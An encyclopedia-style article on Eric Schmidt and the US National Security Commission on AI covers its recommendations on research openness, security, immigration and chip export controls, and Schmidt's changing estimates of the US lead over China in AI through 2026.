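# Eric Schmidt and the National Security Commission on AI on research openness and security

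## The commission, its chairman and the kinds of openness at issue

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body that advised the US government on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2019 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Among other questions, the commission considered whether the United States should share less AI research to deny advances to China. In its Final Report of March 2021, it recommended keeping fundamental research open and admitting more skilled immigrants, while guarding laboratories against theft, concealed foreign ties and partners linked to China's military. Schmidt endorsed these recommendations, and after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he also urged Americans to build more open-source AI.

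### An advisory body

Congress created the commission through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. Members of Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce chose the commissioners, The Washington Times (2021) reported. The full list of 15 came out on 18 January 2019. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, became vice chair. The commissioners included academics, former national security officials and executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Inside Defense.

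The commission's legal mandate covered both sides of the openness question. NSCAI's *Final Report* summarises it as including how to sustain the country's technological advantage, as well as international cooperation, investment in basic research and incentives for sharing data. The commissioners began work in the spring of 2019 and issued interim reports that November and in October 2020. Congress originally set the commission to expire in October 2020 but extended it by a year. The commissioners approved the final text unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

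The commission had little legal power. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a suit over access to the commission's records and meetings, a federal judge found that Congress had given it two duties, to carry out a review and to report on it. It could make no "final and binding" decision, and nothing in the statute or the record suggested that it could compel testimony. Its influence came from persuasion and from drafting ready-made statutory text and executive orders that others could adopt. Congress put some of its proposals into law before the final report appeared.

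The plaintiff in that case, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), is a civil-liberties group in Washington. It sued in 2019, complaining that the commission met in private and published no agendas or minutes. The court ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it also had to open its meetings, a requirement the commission had contested in court. By the time of its final report, NSCAI could cite five public plenary sessions, about 15 hours of streamed deliberation and more than 2,500 released pages as evidence of its commitment to transparency.

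### Schmidt's roles and financial interests

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and was then its executive chairman and technical adviser, according to the Berggruen Institute's biographical page, *Eric E. Schmidt*. He was still advising Google's parent company, Alphabet, when he became the commission's chairman, according to C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security*. From 2016 to 2020 he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the Pentagon on technology. In 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded think tank that took up the commission's themes and hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. The think tank has no mandate from Congress, so its views have Schmidt's backing but not the commission's authority.

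Schmidt's venture funds and other funds in which he holds a stake have invested in at least 57 AI companies, according to another outlet's count cited in PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*.

Those holdings drew criticism while the commission was still sitting. EPIC (2021) obtained records showing that Schmidt's ethics disclosure ran to 38 pages, when such forms usually take a dozen at most. EPIC also drew attention to his role in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that markets AI systems to the Defense Department. The government withheld the entire form, EPIC later wrote, so outsiders could not check its contents against the commission's advice. In December 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the secretary of defense for information about press reports alleging that Schmidt had used his seats on the innovation board and the commission to further his own financial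 interests (Warren, 2022).

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (April 2024) that a foundation that Schmidt and his wife control put nearly $17 million in 2019 into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. In its final report, the commission cited the same firm, a "$60 billion behemoth", as an example of what the West was competing against. The group also obtained emails from September 2019 in which an employee of Schmidt's private venture, Schmidt Futures, asked commission staff to suggest people he might meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. The staff agreed to help. The group said this "could run afoul of ethics rules" but did not find that it had. Schmidt Futures did not answer the group's questions, and the think tank declined to comment.

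Other commissioners worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which sell cloud computing and had something to gain from the commission's proposals. In *Joint Written Testimony*, submitted to two House subcommittees, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) asked for non-defence AI research funding to double annually until it reached $32 billion a year by 2026, and for a national research infrastructure that included cloud computing.

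The conflict of interest over spending is easy to see, but it is much harder to say which position on openness the financial interests favored. An investor in American AI firms might want their secrets guarded or might want free access to everyone else's research, and anyone with a stake in Chinese AI has a reason to oppose restrictions altogether. The criticism is a good reason to examine the commission's arguments closely, but it does not show which of them are wrong.

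### Four kinds of openness, and theft

Schmidt described the problem as a trade-off well before the final report. In 2019 he spoke of hard choices "between maintaining our openness and protecting our innovation economy from strategic competition" (Tadjdeh, 2019). In the 2021 testimony, Schmidt and colleagues wanted to protect American technology "without unduly hindering innovation". Neither phrase specifies what should stay open. Openness covers at least four acts that a government can restrict separately: publishing findings, admitting foreign researchers, releasing code and releasing a model's weights.

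Publishing a paper shares its ideas, but readers still need data, chips and skill to use them. When Google researchers published their 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, engineers in Beijing could read it as soon as engineers in California could.

A doctoral student in an American laboratory learns things that seldom appear in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a long training run from collapsing, and a student who goes home takes that knowledge along. Foreign governments pay graduates to return, and the National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022), a study by the country's main scientific advisory body, lists such incentives among the ways rivals compete for talent. It also notes that more than 70 percent of Chinese graduate students in American science and engineering intend to stay. A ban on their entry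 would therefore deprive the United States of many researchers who would not have returned to China.

Code is the software engineers use to build and train models. Google released its TensorFlow library in November 2015, and any Chinese company could use it for free. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that opens the 2021 report, Schmidt and Work described AI as "dual-use, often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", but added that the need for computing power and data was soaring at the leading edge. On that account, a competitor with the code still lacks the computing power and data, which are the most expensive inputs.

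Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and releasing them gives others much of the benefit of the computing power used to train it. In 2018 Google published the weights of BERT, a language model, including a version for Chinese text. A laboratory that downloaded them could adapt a finished model for a small fraction of the cost of training one, and Google could not take the copies back. A model released this way is called open-weight. Strictly, open-source AI also requires the code and either the training data or a full account of it, though Schmidt and the press often use the term for open-weight models.

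In each of these cases the owner, or the government that issues the visa, chooses to let something out. Theft takes what the owner meant to keep, as when an intruder copies unpublished results from a university server. Better computer security can stop that intruder with little effect on publication, whereas a rule against publishing would leave the server just as exposed. Concealment falls between the two, as when a scientist with an American grant signs a contract with a foreign talent-recruitment programme that requires the scientist to transfer research, and tells neither the university nor the funding agency. The scientist's presence is lawful and the papers may be public, but the people who approved the arrangement did not know its terms.

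The commission tended not to distinguish between these routes. In the report's chapter *Technology Protection*, the commissioners wrote that China "exploits open research environments" through cyber-intrusion, talent recruitment and manipulated research partnerships, though only cyber-intrusion involves breaking in. They also put the cost of Chinese technology theft at $300 billion to $600 billion a year, citing a US counterintelligence official quoted in a newspaper. That estimate does not measure what China gains from open AI research. It covers technology of every kind, and the commissioners counted evasion of export controls and commercial deals for access to intellectual property alongside espionage.

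A National Academies panel found that foreign competition comes increasingly from countries that emulate the American approach, with strong laboratories, imported talent and heavy investment, and less from diverted or stolen technology. Restricting research does little against a rival that can make its own discoveries, and it slows the country that imposes the restrictions. The panel also recognized drawbacks to openness, accepting that China steals intellectual property and observing that the traditional American level of openness assumed an economic and technological dominance that the United States no longer has.

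### The 1985 rule on fundamental research

American policy on publishing research dates from the rivalry with the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet bloc was building weapons with American science, and some wanted tighter controls on papers and on conversations between scientists. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. His panel concluded in 1982 that there had been a significant transfer of technology to the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to it.

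President Reagan set federal policy on research openness in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control of federally funded work, agencies must use classification, and each must decide whether to classify before it awards a grant. Agencies must also review their grants periodically for potential classification. They may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified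 work "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

Academics were relieved, but for some the relief was brief. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. The directive's closing exception does leave room for other laws, including export controls. Even so, its principles still largely govern federal research policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025).

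NSDD-189 covers less than its reputation suggests. It protects the conduct and reporting of federally funded research at universities and laboratories. It does not determine who gets a visa or require companies to publish or withhold their own code and weights. Companies produced much of the most important AI work of the past decade, so a commission could fully endorse the directive and still leave a large part of the openness question unanswered.

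### The setting in 2020 and early 2021

The commission wrote its report while federal prosecutors were pursuing cases over research ties with China. The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, and the programme soon extended to academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or appointments. In May 2020 President Trump suspended the entry of certain Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian science serves the armed forces. That summer federal agents arrested several Chinese researchers on visa fraud charges, accusing them of concealing links to the People's Liberation Army. Prosecutors dropped those cases in July 2021, and the department ended the China Initiative in February 2022, after academics and civil-rights groups complained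 that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

The National Science Foundation sought advice from JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government on security. In a December 2019 study, which NSCAI quotes, JASON found problems with "research transparency, lack of reciprocity in collaborations" and the reporting of commitments and conflicts of interest. These are failures of candour and fair dealing, which a scientist can commit without leaking secrets. JASON therefore recommended that universities and funding agencies treat undisclosed foreign commitments as breaches of research integrity, and that the government reaffirm NSDD-189.

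Federal policy moved the same way on 14 January 2021, when Trump, in his last week in office, issued NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum to protect government-funded research from foreign interference. The rules that developed around it require researchers to disclose their foreign ties. According to the Congressional Research Service, they target risky relationships and behaviour more than the flow of information. The commission submitted its final report less than seven weeks after the memorandum.

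## The 2021 report: protecting research while admitting more foreign talent

In chapter 14 of their report, on technology protection, the NSCAI commissioners accused China of exploiting open American laboratories but argued against closing them. They warned that too little protection would give competitors "unacceptable levels of access to sensitive technologies", while too much could stifle innovation and make the United States less competitive. They saw no need to cut most research ties with China. Those ties, they wrote, kept Americans in touch with the best Chinese work and brought in doctoral students, 85 to 90 percent of whom stayed in the country after graduating.

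The stay rate comes from a 2020 study by Remco Zwetsloot, who researches technology and migration. It covers people who finish doctorates, which helps explain why it is higher than the National Academies' figure for Chinese graduate students in general. Federal surveys broadly support it. More than 85 percent of Chinese students completing an American doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) say they intend to stay. About 77 percent of foreign students of all nationalities who earned such doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the United States when surveyed later. By one estimate, only about 23 percent of foreigners in American master's programmes join the US workforce. The commission's argument is therefore strongest for doctoral students, but even for them a stay rate measures only where people live, and a scientist who stays can still send data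 to Beijing.

### Protecting laboratories

The chapter's *Blueprint for Action*, which assigns each measure to Congress or an agency, would give universities more information about their foreign partners. The commissioners asked Congress to pass a modified version of the Academic Research Protection Act, a 2020 bill that would set up a National Commission on Research Protection and a clearinghouse for unclassified intelligence on threats to universities. They also wanted a government-sponsored research-integrity centre at a university, where a department considering a partnership with a laboratory in Wuhan, for example, could get advice and risk-assessment tools.

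The director of national intelligence would publish a searchable database of institutions with a record of improper technology transfer, intellectual property theft or cyber espionage. According to the blueprint, visiting scholars from PLA institutions often play down their military ties or give an innocuous alternative name for their university. The database would help American professors identify the real institution, and listed organisations could appeal.

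Federal agencies would adopt a single machine-readable format for grant applications. Software could then spot a scientist who disclosed a laboratory in China to one agency but not to another. Congress would pay for compliance staff to act on what the software found.

The commissioners wanted anyone who recruits Americans for a foreign talent programme to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, with a right to contest the requirement. Unlike grant disclosure, which scientists must make, this puts the duty on the recruiter. Talent programmes are hard to define, however. The White House science office's definition covers any effort to recruit scientists or students that a foreign government funds "directly or indirectly", which would include an ordinary German state fellowship. The commissioners conceded in an endnote that Congress would need a clearer definition. Recruiters can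 also change their names. China has since restructured its best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, and now runs it as Qiming.

The blueprint describes cybersecurity as "perhaps the most important and actionable layer" of protection, because someone who steals training data or a trained model essentially gets "access to a final product". A thief who steals the plans for a jet engine still has to build it, but stolen model weights can be used as soon as suitable chips are available. The commissioners wanted grant recipients to show periodically that they followed good security practice. Government laboratories would have to encrypt critical data and undergo regular audits, and universities doing sensitive work would get cloud credits for secure storage. These conditions are tied to federal money, so they would do little to protect valuable models that companies train with their own money.

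The commissioners expected little from the United States acting alone, because about a third of Thousand Talents awardees were in other countries, mainly Britain, Germany and Singapore. They therefore proposed an annual meeting of allied education, science and industry ministers on research security. They also wanted the State Department to promote open fundamental research abroad, on the model of NSDD-189.

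### Admitting more scientists

An article posted in March 2021 by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, sets out at length the main argument of Chapter 10, which concerns talent. The commissioners wrote that restricting immigration was "far too blunt a tool" for preventing technology transfer. It would slow American innovation and leave China with people it would otherwise lose. It would also tempt US companies to move research to wherever the talent was, possibly to China, where the research would be harder to protect. Admitting more Chinese scientists, by contrast, would force the Communist Party either to accept a growing brain drain or to stop its citizens studying in America.

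The largest measures proposed in *The Talent Competition Blueprint for Action* concern green cards, which grant permanent residence. Foreigners who earned a STEM doctorate from an accredited American university would receive one if they had a job offer in a STEM field and posed no security risk. The FBI and intelligence agencies would vet them, and their green cards would not count against the overall or per-country caps. Congress would also double the annual number of employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000. Fewer than half of the existing 140,000 go to the workers themselves, because spouses and children also count towards the cap.

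One new visa would admit entrepreneurs based on the capital they had raised and the jobs they would create for Americans. Another would admit students, researchers and technologists in fields that the National Science Foundation would identify every three years as emerging or disruptive. The commissioners also wanted to make the O-1 visa easier to get. It is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no annual cap, but applicants have to meet three of eight criteria that favor academics, so a first-rate engineer who has never published a major paper can struggle to qualify.

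The commissioners proposed admitting more foreign talent in addition to training Americans, and in the same blueprint they requested $7.2 billion over five years for STEM scholarships, fellowships and postdoctoral positions. They admitted that giving a green card to everyone with a STEM doctorate who passed vetting was a "very aggressive maneuver", and they relied on the vetting to make it safe.

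### Three applicants under two sets of visa rules

The commission wanted to revise President Trump's May 2020 suspension of entry. That order, the White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020), applies to Chinese nationals seeking student or exchange visas above undergraduate level if they have studied at, worked for, done research for or receive funding from an entity that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. The commission proposed a special case-by-case review of advanced-degree students and researchers with ties to research institutions affiliated with the military or intelligence services of "designated countries of concern". This review would cover more countries than the proclamation does, but it might cover fewer Chinese organisations, because a private company can support military-civil fusion without being a military research institution.

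Three invented applicants show the differences. Lin, a Chinese citizen, is finishing a doctorate in machine learning in Michigan and has a job offer from an American chip designer. The FBI finds nothing against her. Under the commission's plan, she gets a green card without joining a queue. Under the existing rules, she can work for up to three years after graduating, but to stay longer she will probably need an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. Employers registered more than 358,000 candidates for 85,000 H-1B places in 2025, according to *Keeping our Promises* (2026), Jeremy Neufeld's testimony to Congress for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. If Lin gets an H-1B, she then joins a green-card backlog of more than a million approved petitions.

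Zhao declares a master's degree from the National University of Defense Technology, which the PLA runs, when he applies to do a doctorate in computer vision in the United States. The proclamation bars him unless officials decide that his field would not help military-civil fusion, which is unlikely for computer vision, or that his entry serves the national interest or law enforcement. Under the commission's plan, a consular officer with special training and analytical support examines his record and may still refuse him. The commissioners call this review "risk-based" but set no other standard, so the decision depends heavily on the officer's discretion. The proclamation does not cover an equivalent applicant from a Russian military institute, but under the commission's plan he would face the same review if the government designated Russia.

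Wu has the same degree as Zhao but gives her university's alternative name. An officer finds that name in the database and concludes that she meant to hide the connection. The commission's plan bans her from entering. The proclamation already excludes her because of the connection, and if she has entered through wilful misrepresentation, it makes her a priority for removal. The blueprint offers listed organisations an appeal but provides none for Wu, who might say that her university told her to use that name.

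The proclamation gives Zhao little reason to be honest, since he will almost certainly be refused if he declares the tie and might get in if he hides it. A real review with a penalty for concealment reverses that incentive, provided officers admit some of the people who declare their ties.

### Deterrence, and what a tie reveals

Vetting could drive away the people the commission hoped to attract. Zwetsloot (2021) cites surveys in which about 60 percent of advanced STEM talent living abroad would consider moving to the United States and about 10 percent would consider China. These shares had changed little in a decade. But he also found that visa problems had contributed to a recent fall in international STEM enrolment. People who give up on the United States now have better alternatives. In 2020, 71 Chinese universities ranked in the world's top 500, up from 23 in 2010.

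The best evidence on deterrence concerns delay. Neufeld cites an estimate that each additional year of waiting for a green card lowers the retention rate of new PhDs by more than five percentage points. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, expected about 10,000 green cards a year for STEM doctorates, a manageable number of security checks. If each check took a few months, Lin would still be much better off than in the present queue. A check with no deadline could recreate the queue the commission wanted to abolish. None of these figures separates the effect of security screening from that of cost, caps or general uncertainty.

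Ties to an institution are a weaker guide to risk than the proclamation assumes. In June 2026 the Defense Department updated its list of "Chinese military companies" to 188 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that applicants with links to a listed company may now be denied a visa, although some of the companies have few or no military contracts. Baidu is on the list because of its affiliation with China's industry ministry. The same rule could therefore apply to a former Baidu intern and a weapons engineer. TIME reports that around 1,000 Chinese scholars lost visas under the proclamation, but that figure doesn't show how many of them had passed on any research.

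A degree from a PLA university is still a sensible reason to look more closely at an applicant, since those universities send people abroad to gather knowledge for defense work. Deliberately hiding ties is stronger evidence because it depends on what the applicant did rather than where they studied. But that evidence is weaker when disclosing the ties would almost certainly lead to refusal, since harmless applicants then also have a reason to hide them.

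### Objections from universities, civil-rights groups and China hawks

Universities had objected to the proclamation before the commission reported. In June 2020, the South China Morning Post described broad anxiety, particularly in California, about losing an essential source of research talent. The Association of American Universities has since stressed how much the country depends on immigrants, and its *New Report Says U.S. Needs to Step Up in Global Competition* cites figures that 43 percent of doctorate-level scientists and engineers in 2021 were foreign-born, as were 56 percent of STEM doctorate holders in defense-related industries. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the STEM workforce as a whole. This evidence supports chapter 10, and the complaint about the proclamation supports individual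 review, though universities would also have to do much of the compliance work in chapter 14.

Civil-rights groups fear that security checks become racial profiling. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. *Trump's New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars Betrays Americans' Core Values*, from the San Francisco-based Asian Law Caucus, compared the policy to the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 and complained that officials were targeting people for their nationality without disclosing the grounds or the process. The criticism applies in part to the commission's plan. Because the plan would review individuals from several countries, nationality alone would not decide the outcome. But applicants would have no appeal, so the complaint about due process still applies.

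Senator Tom Cotton proposed much tighter limits, which would keep Chinese nationals out of STEM courses but let them study subjects such as the humanities. The best argument for a ban is that vetting covers only a person's past. Lin's record is clean today, but Beijing could put pressure on her family in ten years. Schmidt told a congressional hearing that the commission had found Chinese researchers to be the leading authors of key AI papers, and that getting rid of them all would "hurt America's AI leadership". His answer does not remove the risk of later pressure from Beijing, but the loss he described is larger and more certain.

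Supporters of immigration can overstate their case too. Neufeld cites Erdal Arikan, a Turkish scientist who trained at Caltech and MIT but could not get a green card. Arikan went home and invented the polar codes now used in 5G networks. Neufeld argues that the United States would lead in 5G if Arikan had stayed. But Arikan published his codes in 2009, and engineers at the Chinese company Huawei built on them. A green card might have gained the United States a distinguished professor without stopping Huawei from using his work.

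### What became of the proposals

The commissioners had presented admitting more foreign talent and protecting research together, but Congress included only new research-security rules in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and left out the green-card provisions that the House had approved.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Uniform grant disclosure | Congress mandated disclosure of outside support shortly before the report appeared; agencies later adopted common forms |
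| Research-integrity centre | The 2022 act called for a similar body, and the National Science Foundation launched the SECURE Center in 2024 |
| National Commission on Research Protection | Congress did not pass the 2020 bill |
| Registration of talent-programme recruiters | The 2022 act instead barred federally funded researchers from "malign" talent programmes |
| Database of risky institutions | The Defense Department began publishing a narrower list in 2023 |
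| Laboratory cybersecurity | NSPM-33 requires security programmes at institutions with large federal research budgets |
| Case-by-case visa review | Proclamation 10043 stayed in force instead |
| Green cards for STEM doctorates | The House passed a version in February 2022; negotiators dropped it |
| Twice as many employment-based green cards | Congress kept the 1990 cap |
| Entrepreneur visa | The House bill included one, which also fell; officials revived a temporary entry scheme for founders in 2021 |
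| Emerging-technology visa | Congress did not create one |
| Easier O-1 visas | Officials issued clearer guidance in January 2022, and STEM use rose by a third in two years |

The disclosure mandate and NSPM-33 were already in place when the commission reported, so it cannot take credit for them. The commissioners commended Congress for the mandate. By May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, federal rules also required certain researchers to take security training and agencies to assess risks. The service cautioned that some of these policies might discourage foreign scientists from coming to the United States.

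Supporters of the green-card measure tried again in 2022 with an amendment to the annual defense bill. The House Rules Committee blocked a vote because the amendment was not budget-neutral. The executive branch had limited power to act alone. After it issued new guidance in 2022, the share of advanced-degree STEM petitions using a waiver that lets applicants sponsor themselves rose from about 9 percent to 37 percent, but the cap on green cards did not change.

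### Visa policy in 2025 and 2026

Proclamation 10043 outlasted the administration that issued it. The University of Massachusetts (2020) still told students about the ban in guidance it updated in August 2024, and Chodorow Law Offices treated the ban as current in June 2026.

The Trump administration added broader restrictions that have little to do with research security. In September 2025 it imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers entering from abroad. The fee does not apply to people changing status from a student visa, so Lin would avoid it, but a laboratory hiring someone like her directly from Beijing would have to pay it. Neufeld calculates that the fee would probably have blocked 14,000 PhDs whom universities and other employers exempt from the H-1B cap recruited from abroad between 2017 and 2022. New rules also weight the H-1B lottery towards senior workers, which puts recent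 graduates at a disadvantage. New international enrolment fell by 17 percent in autumn 2025. In September 2026 the president issued a second proclamation on the subject, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced fixed limits on the stays of foreign students and exchange visitors, who could previously remain until their programme ended (The Express Tribune, *US to tighten visa rules for foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists*, 2026). The limit for students is four years, and many American doctorates take longer. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) described growing concern among current and prospective Chinese students.

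The president had meanwhile said that he would welcome large numbers of Chinese students, to the dismay of some of his supporters. *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), a Fox News opinion piece, called for major cuts, arguing that universities offer "enormous espionage opportunities". China is now competing for foreign talent too, and in March 2026 its legislature adopted a five-year plan that includes an immigration system for high-tech talent from abroad.

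## Chip controls and Schmidt's changing estimate of the US lead

The commissioners wanted most AI research to stay open, so they chose to slow China's military use of AI by restricting hardware. They wrote in the technology-protection *Blueprint for Action* that export controls on algorithms would "likely be ineffective given their widespread availability and commercial use". Chipmaking machines are much easier to withhold. The most advanced are the size of a bus, cost well over $100 million each and need the manufacturer's technicians to keep them running.

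### Chipmaking equipment as the chokepoint

The blueprint supports controlling a piece of hardware only if the United States makes it alone or with a few close allies, it is essential to cutting-edge defense applications, and withholding it would have a large strategic effect with little harm to American industry. General-purpose chips do not meet these conditions. The commissioners warned that sweeping controls on them would badly hurt American chipmakers and could leave the country less competitive in microelectronics overall.

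The commissioners wanted to restrict two types of high-end lithography machine. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, which fit more transistors onto a chip. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the older argon fluoride immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light and a film of water between lens and wafer. The commissioners included the older machines because they can still produce chips at the 16-nanometre generation and below. China took 29 percent of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018, and none of the largest or most sophisticated equipment makers was Chinese.

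The commission therefore asked the US, Dutch and Japanese governments to deny export licenses for such machines to China by default. The policy would also cover components such as mirrors and light sources, which would make it harder for Chinese factories to repair the equipment they already had. The commission wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making chips. A generation is a move to a finer manufacturing process, which leading chipmakers have usually made every two or three years. Schmidt told senators that the necessary steps would be "long and complicated and painful". He also acknowledged that anyone who wanted a leading chip would probably buy it from TSMC in Taiwan, which meant that much of the lead the commission hoped to preserve was not in American factories.

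The commissioners proposed much lighter controls on finished AI chips. American sellers would certify that their high-end chips were not for mass surveillance and would report sales to China. The commissioners conceded that such controls would not stop a determined adversary. They also doubted that the Commerce Department had the technical staff to design good controls. By March 2021 the department had not named a single "emerging" or "foundational" technology, although a 2018 law required it to list them.

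In October 2022, the Biden administration went well beyond the commission's advice by restricting sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their own equipment controls in 2023. Schmidt now says he worked on chip limits while at the commission. He did support them, but the commission's 2021 report did not recommend a general ban on selling AI chips to China, and the commission had closed a year before the government imposed one.

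### The estimates from 2017 to 2026

Schmidt was addressing different questions when he estimated the US lead. In November 2017, an audience member at a Washington summit asked him how likely the United States was to remain a dominant AI player in five years. In his forecast, which appears in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said the two countries might be level by then. In House testimony, Schmidt (2020) cited an index of 150 indicators that gave the United States almost twice China's score but projected that China would take the lead in five to ten years. He thought that was "about right".

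Schmidt gave his best-known estimate of the US lead at a Senate hearing on 23 February 2021, six days before the commission submitted its report. In his written statement, published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (2022), he offered his views "in my personal capacity", though he said that many of them previewed the commission's conclusions. His estimate, quoted in Competition Policy International's *Former Google Exec Warns Of China's Tech Advances* (2021), began with the words "we believe". He made an exception for face recognition, where he said China was well ahead, according to the South China Morning Post.

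After his first visit to China in three years, Schmidt gave TIME a longer estimate of the US lead, and Analytics India Magazine reported a similar figure from a Washington expo in 2024. That November he changed his mind, both in a Bloomberg interview and at a Harvard forum. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* excerpts the interview, and *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) covers the forum. Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025) reports his remarks from September 2025.

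The 2026 figure reached many people through a video clip that spread in China in June. ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) traced the clip to an expo in Washington the month before, and English-language records confirm the date. Schmidt's think tank, SCSP (2026), announced in a press release that its AI+ Expo would run from 7 to 9 May. SCSP (2026) posted the full video on 13 May, with a caption that lists a passage on China and DeepSeek. Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt* provides a transcript. Schmidt repeated the estimate at a San Francisco summit on 22 October, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026).

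| Date | Setting | Schmidt's words | What he was judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Think-tank summit | "our lead will continue over the next five years" | Overall dominance in AI, as a forecast |
| February 2021 | Senate hearing | "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10" | Emerging technology, chiefly AI |
| Before the 2024 election | Magazine interview | "two to three years behind the U.S. right now" | China's AI capabilities |
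| 2024, before November | Washington expo | "well ahead two or three years, probably" | AI in general |
| November 2024 | Bloomberg interview | "caught up or they're very close behind" | Large language models |
| November 2024 | Harvard forum | No figure; reporters wrote that he said the US was falling behind | The race to build more powerful AI |
| September 2025 | Podcast | "applying it to everything" | China's use of AI in practice |
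| May 2026 | Washington expo | "China's within 6 months" | The best models |
| October 2026 | San Francisco summit | About six months, as reported in Chinese | AI technology in general |

Schmidt's estimate of the US lead grew between 2021 and 2024, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and then fell almost to zero within a few months. He told Bloomberg that he had thought China was two to two and a half years behind until it released language models, including Alibaba's Qwen, that rivalled the best American ones. Around the turn of the year he said that China had caught up over the previous six months "in a way that is remarkable", according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*.

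Schmidt's estimate of the US lead later increased. In May 2026 he recalled that a year earlier he had put China one to two years behind, a wider gap than he had described in November 2024. In December 2025 he was warning that China might fall behind for lack of capital, as Chang reported in *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*. That month Schmidt (2025) argued in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* that the United States could remain the leader only if it competed on all fronts.

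Schmidt has seldom explained how he arrives at his estimates. In May 2026 he attributed the six-month figure to "the most recent analysis" without naming it. He also tends to give them while asking for something. At the 2021 hearing he urged senators to adopt the commission's recommendations, and a short lead made the request more urgent. His figures are best read as the impressions of a well-connected investor who talks to engineers in both countries.

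### Leaks, stockpiles and workarounds

At Harvard in November 2024, Schmidt said that he and others had always known they could not contain software, because "it leaks", which was also the commission's view of algorithms. Schmidt and the others had expected to limit China's hardware and network performance instead, "and it worked for a while". He said Chinese companies then appeared to have "been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off". He also credited China's subsidies and more plentiful electricity, which export controls were not meant to remove.

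Mao and Patel took Schmidt to mean that Chinese firms had matched American hardware by building powerful chips of their own, but he claimed less than that in the words they quote. A company can assemble enough chips by stockpiling them before a ban, buying weaker versions designed to comply with the rules, smuggling them or renting computers abroad. Schmidt said in May 2026 that China had come close to the top American models "with much, much less powerful hardware", and he named Huawei's Ascend chip.

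By then Schmidt was giving more weight to engineering. He said Chinese developers had found software methods to get around delays and the limits of their chips' design. Training a large model means dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle. Engineers can hide some of that delay by having each chip compute one part of the problem while it sends the results of another. They can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but that takes more electricity, which is one reason China's power supply matters.

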